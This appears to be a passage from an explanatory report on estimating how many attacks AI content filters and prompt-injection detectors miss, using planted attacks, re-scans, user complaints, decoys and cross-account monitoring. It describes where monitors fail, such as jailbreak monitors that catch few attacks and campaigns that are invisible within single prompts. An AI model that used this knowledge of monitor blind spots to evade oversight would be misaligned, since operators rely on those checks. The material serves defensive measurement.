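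In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer enforcement mistakes. The change tests how the two kinds of figure behave when a company loosens its filter. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals fell by as much as half in some categories and that Meta found less content before users reported it. Particle.news' *Meta’s Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase*, an aggregator's summary, puts total removals at about 1.6 billion in the first quarter, down from nearly 2.4 billion.

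Prevalence did not fall with the removal counts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says it was largely unchanged for most problem areas, while enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09%, and that bullying and harassment also increased. Meta attributed the rise in violent content partly to more people sharing it and partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. Someone who saw only the removal counts could have concluded that users were posting far less harmful material.

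Flat prevalence is weaker evidence than it looks here, because Meta loosened some of its rules as well as their enforcement. When a rule gets narrower, some posts stop counting as violations, and prevalence falls even if users see the same posts. Material that the old rules prohibited could therefore have increased even though the figure stayed flat.

Meta's later reports show how much labelling affects the results. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement, not to more views. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributes increases in nudity, violent content and bullying largely to changes in reviewer training. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts violent content at 0.20–0.21% of Facebook views by the second quarter of 2026, more than twice the level of early 2025. Meta attributes the latest part of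 that rise to real-world events, but some of the earlier part came from reviewers learning to recognise more violations.

The same report credits language models that close gaps in enforcement for a fall in the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* announced that the company's next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence. If the new figure comes from those tools and the old one from people, part of the fall could be due to differences in how the two label content.

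OpenAI faced the same difficulty in October 2025, when it estimated how many ChatGPT conversations show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* cautions that these conversations are so rare that small differences in method can significantly change the figures. At a true prevalence of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, for example, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.05% would report 0.14%, and one with a rate of 0.1% would report 0.19%. A company that switched from the first to the second between reports would show a rise of more than a third, even if the true prevalence had not changed. As with a detector update, the company can keep readers from mistaking this for a real increase by running both methods on one period's sample and publishing both results.

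## Evidence that does not pass through the filter

Measuring the running example's low-scoring misses by random audit would take about 150,000 labels. An operator who can't label that many can use other evidence that is available whether or not the filter flagged anything. The operator can plant attacks, rescan old traffic with a better detector, collect cases that cause visible trouble, and track what accounts do over weeks, though none of these methods finds every miss.

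### Planted attacks

An operator can send its own attacks through the live filter and count the flags. If it sends 200 attacks of one kind and the filter catches 150, the filter's sensitivity to that kind is about 75%, with a 95% interval of 69% to 81%. If reviewers have confirmed 600 real attacks of that kind among the month's flags, dividing 600 by 75% gives an estimated total of 800, with a range of about 740 to 870.

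The running example actually contains 1,000 attacks. The estimate is too low if the real attacks include kinds that the operator didn't plant. For example, the filter might catch 570 of 760 attacks of the planted kind but only 30 of 240 attacks of another kind. Planting 2,000 attacks instead of 200 would narrow the interval for the catch rate to 73–77% but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 1,000.

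Software engineers had adopted this method by the 1970s, calling it error seeding. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 study by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills, who suggested adding known errors to a program before someone debugs it. Suppose a program has 80 errors, though nobody knows the number, and a tester adds 20. A debugger who doesn't know which errors are planted finds 25, of which 5 are planted. That is a quarter of the planted errors, so the debugger has presumably found a quarter of the original errors too. Dividing the 20 original errors found by 0.25 gives an estimate of 80. With 6 planted errors among the 25, the estimate would be 63, and with 4 it would be 105.

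The institute's researchers doubted that all errors are equally easy to find. If no debugger can find some errors, the method counts only the easier ones. They therefore also derived estimates for errors grouped by difficulty, which assume that someone can assign each error to its group once it is found. An operator can similarly plant several kinds of attack and calculate a sensitivity for each, but cannot plant a kind that nobody there has thought of.

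A flag on a planted item doesn't prove that the detector recognised the attack. *SkillSecurer* (2026) tests scanners for agent skills using a program that writes an attack adapted to each skill and records what it changed, so the researchers could check whether a scanner's findings pointed to the planted text. Findings from fixed rules often pointed to something else. One scanner's high total came partly from overlapping rules, and the researchers warn against reading it as a number of attacks. An operator can check for unrelated flags by also sending the same 200 items without the attacks. If the filter flags 50 of the clean versions, some of the 150 catches probably have nothing to do with the attacks. The operator also has to subtract the planted items from the dashboard count, because 150 extra flags on top of 1,599 would look like a 9% rise.

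### Re-scanning stored traffic

An operator who has kept June's requests can run a newer detector over them in July. Suppose the newer detector catches the 600 attacks that the old one caught and 250 more. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so a person may have to read about 1,250 newly flagged requests to confirm the 250 attacks. The operator then knows that at least 850 attacks arrived and that the old detector's sensitivity was at most 600 ÷ 850, or 71%. The old detector may have missed more than 250 attacks because both detectors can miss the same attack, as they do with 150 attacks in this example.

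As with the March and May inputs, the re-scan also distinguishes the effect of a better detector from a real rise in attacks. If the new detector goes live in July and reviewers confirm 900 attacks among its flags, the comparable figure for June is 850, not 600, so the rise is 6% rather than 50%. Even 6% may be too low. The vendor probably trained the new detector on attacks that had already surfaced, so it may recognise June's attacks better than July's.

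Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, researchers at the security company Symantec, used stored data to look for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the public knows of it. They took flaws that had since been disclosed, searched records of files downloaded by 11 million real computers for malicious files that exploited them, and checked which of those files had appeared before the disclosure. The Register (2012) reports that they identified 18 such attacks between 2008 and 2011, 11 of them previously undetected, and that a typical one lasted 312 days. The count of 18 is also a minimum, because the search could find only attacks on flaws that were eventually disclosed.

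A second detector is most informative when it works differently from the one it checks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a monitor that combines prompts with known harmful questions, runs each combination through a language model, and checks whether the answer is harmful. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output, and it did worse overall than the researchers' continually updated classifier. But it was better at finding kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the training data. The monitor misses far too many attacks to be used for counting them, but the operator can plant each new kind it finds in the next test.

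*LeakSealer* (2025) groups similar conversations from the stored history so that a person can inspect one group at a time. Repeating the analysis shows how jailbreak patterns change. An attack that appeared only once may not form a group.

### Cases that surface on their own

Some successful attacks are discovered without a detector, for instance when a customer complains that an assistant sent an email nobody had asked for. If each success has probability q of being discovered this way, then k discovered cases give an estimate of k ÷ q successes. With q at 10%, five cases give an estimate of 50, with a range of about 16 to 117 from chance alone.

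When no successful attacks have surfaced, k ÷ q is zero, but the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ q, or about 30 successful attacks if q is 10%.

| Surfaced cases | q = 20% | q = 10% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to about 15 successes | up to about 30 | up to about 300 |
| 5 | about 25 | about 50 | about 500 |

An operator could measure q, the share of successful attacks that get reported, with a staged exercise. Suppose testers, without telling the support desk, carry out 60 successful attacks on the accounts of consenting colleagues, and 6 are reported. That puts q at 10%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 20%. For a month without reports, the upper limit on successful attacks would then be between 15 and 60, depending on where q lies in that interval. Colleagues who know an exercise is coming may be more alert than customers, which would make the measured q too high.

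Another way to estimate q is to start from successful attacks found without user reports. If a re-scan with a new detector finds 100 missed attacks that the model obeyed, and users had reported 4 of them, q is about 4%. This is another capture–recapture estimate, so the true q is probably lower if users and the new detector tend to miss the same attacks.

The multipliers for foodborne illness are values of 1 ÷ q. They imply that laboratories counted about 4% of illnesses from *E. coli* O157 but about 1% of those from other strains. If q differs fourfold between strains of one bacterium, it is hard to defend using a single value for every kind of attack on an AI system. Users will probably complain about an injection that deletes their files, but they may not complain about one that quietly copies them. Someone who jailbreaks a model wanted the harmful answer and has no reason to report it.

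Victims can notice an attack without noticing that AI was involved. In most of the AI-assisted intrusions that Check Point Research documented over a year, AI's role came to light through the attackers' mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, not through the victim's detection. One reason is that malware written with AI's help usually contains no AI when it runs, so it looks like any other malware. Check Point's finding covers only intrusions in which someone noticed AI's role, and it can't be used to estimate how many others there were.

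Publicity changes q. Suppose attackers succeed 80 times in each of two months, and a news story appears between them. If users who have read it report 15% of cases instead of 5%, reports rise from 4 to 12. Publicity can also bring more attacks. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on a software flaw increased by up to 100,000-fold after its disclosure. A tripling of reports after a news story could therefore come from more attacks, more attentive users or both, and an operator would have to repeat the staged exercise to see how much q had changed.

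Complaints can also reveal false alarms. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts for breaking its policies, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans were 11% of the appeals but 0.4% of all bans. If bans that weren't appealed were mistaken as often as those that were, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. The true number is probably lower, because people who are wrongly banned have more reason to appeal. But appeals cannot reveal misses, because a user Anthropic failed to catch has no ban to appeal.

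### Bug bounties and decoys

A bug bounty pays outside researchers to report flaws. Each confirmed report proves that a particular attack works, and the operator can add that attack to the planted set. But the number of reports, such as HackerOne's total, doesn't indicate how many attackers use the flaws.

A decoy is a system with no genuine users, set up to attract attackers. Since everything sent to it is presumably an attack, the operator can see which attacks the filter missed as well as which it caught. Pangea, an AI security company, ran something close to a decoy in March 2025, when it invited the public to get past the filters in three virtual rooms of increasing difficulty. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that more than 800 participants made nearly 330,000 attempts, about one in ten of which got past basic protections.

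Those figures average about 410 attempts per participant. If one attempt in ten succeeded, someone who tried that often would succeed about 40 times, so a filter can stop 90% of attempts and still fail to stop most of the people making them. BetaNews also notes that the same text could fail once and succeed later. Testers who plant attacks should therefore send each one several times and report how often the filter caught it.

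The participants in Pangea's challenge were volunteers playing a game with goals the company had set, so the mix of techniques partly reflects the design of the game's rooms, although Pangea's chief executive said the challenge had given the company visibility into "real-world tactics". Unannounced decoys on the internet avoid this problem, but attackers who choose their victims carefully are unlikely to visit them.

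### Patterns across accounts

Some abuse contains no harmful message. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives this example and describes how Anthropic monitors Claude when it operates a computer. A language model condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of those summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern and possible harms. People review suspicious users by reading the interactions that the report cites and a random sample of others.

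The instructions list the harms to look for but also include a request to flag anything else plainly harmful, and the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list. Reviewers judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough for deciding whether something was harmful. But they read only the conversations of users the model had flagged, so this system also misses some harm. Sumers and colleagues compared its harm ratings with reviewers' judgements but give no figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the company's investigations, which use this method, as a safety net for harms that its standard detection misses.

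Attacks can also show up as patterns across many accounts. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A typical prompt made the ordinary request that Claude act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. A filter that judged one prompt at a time would probably have counted no attacks.

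Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put DeepSeek's activity at 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, compared with 150,000 in the February account. The eightyfold difference is not a growth rate, because the February figure has no stated period and Anthropic strengthened its classifiers for such campaigns during 2026.

The September report also describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised its service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude handled about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 invented personas, in chats with at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". It becomes clear only by comparing the chats with what the apps promised their users.

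OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI's investigators look at an actor's behaviour over time and compare it with outside evidence. They matched one group of Chinese-language accounts to phishing campaigns reported by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. In at least one case, the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, a connection no filter could detect from a prompt.

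An operation may use ChatGPT for only a small part of its work. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the website of a supposed think tank. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. ChatGPT had written the posts that promoted the site but not the articles. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026), investigators linked a set of X accounts spreading false claims about a ChatGPT data leak to users OpenAI had banned, because the accounts interacted with and amplified the banned users' posts. None of the false claims appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

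These investigations also miss some activity. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that investigators get "just a glimpse" of actors who use several companies' models, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Companies can help each other see more by publishing what they find. Anthropic's detailed description of an influence operation it exposed in 2025 allowed OpenAI to connect it with one that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024.

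Investigators often start from what the filter flags. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. It blocked every exchange associated with the request, so the filter's record showed a complete success. Investigators looked further and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some at military institutions, in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Abuse that the filter never flags provides no such lead. Anthropic also ran a search based on who was asking. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

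Statistics from investigations depend on detection, as a filter's counts do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

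The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.50 to 1.28. Better detection could explain the whole rise only if investigators became 2.5 times as good at finding and documenting higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large change in six months, so some of the rise is probably real. Guru and colleagues also point to a shift towards techniques that attackers use once inside a network. But that evidence comes from the same 832 accounts, so a change in which accounts investigators found could also produce that shift.

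### Combining the sources

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google combines several of these sources to protect Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. Google collects attacks from its own testers, from programs that generate and vary attacks, from its bug bounty, and from public disclosures. It reproduces each one, checks for duplicates and adds it to a single catalogue. Software then generates variants, some for training the detectors and some for testing them. Finally, Google simulates attacks on the products with and without a given defence.

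Some attacks that a filter catches would have failed anyway, so the comparison counts successful attacks with and without the filter. If 200 planted attacks succeed 40 times without the filter and 12 times with it, the filter prevented 28 successes, however many it flagged. Google supplies the attacks, so it doesn't have to wait for rare real ones.

The length of the catalogue doesn't show how often anyone attacks Workspace, and Gavish publishes no success rates. The test variants come from the same catalogue as the training variants, so a detector may do better on them than on an unfamiliar attack, as PIGuard did on BIPIA. The four sources Gavish lists don't include users' complaints or stored traffic, which can reveal attacks testers didn't imagine.

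An operator with all of these sources can check one against another, because

surfaced cases = misses × success rate × q

In the example, 40 of 200 planted attacks succeed without the filter, a success rate of 20%. Biswas's tests suggest that missed attacks work about as often as caught ones, so the operator can apply this rate to the misses. With q at 10%, each surfaced case corresponds to 50 missed attacks. Eight surfaced cases in June would imply about 400 misses, which is consistent with the re-scan's minimum of 250.

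If 24 cases had surfaced, they would imply about 1,200 misses. Even if q were 20%, the top of the range from the staged exercise, the estimate would be 600, more than twice what the re-scan found. The most likely explanation would be a kind of attack that neither detector recognises, and the operator could start looking for it in the 24 cases.
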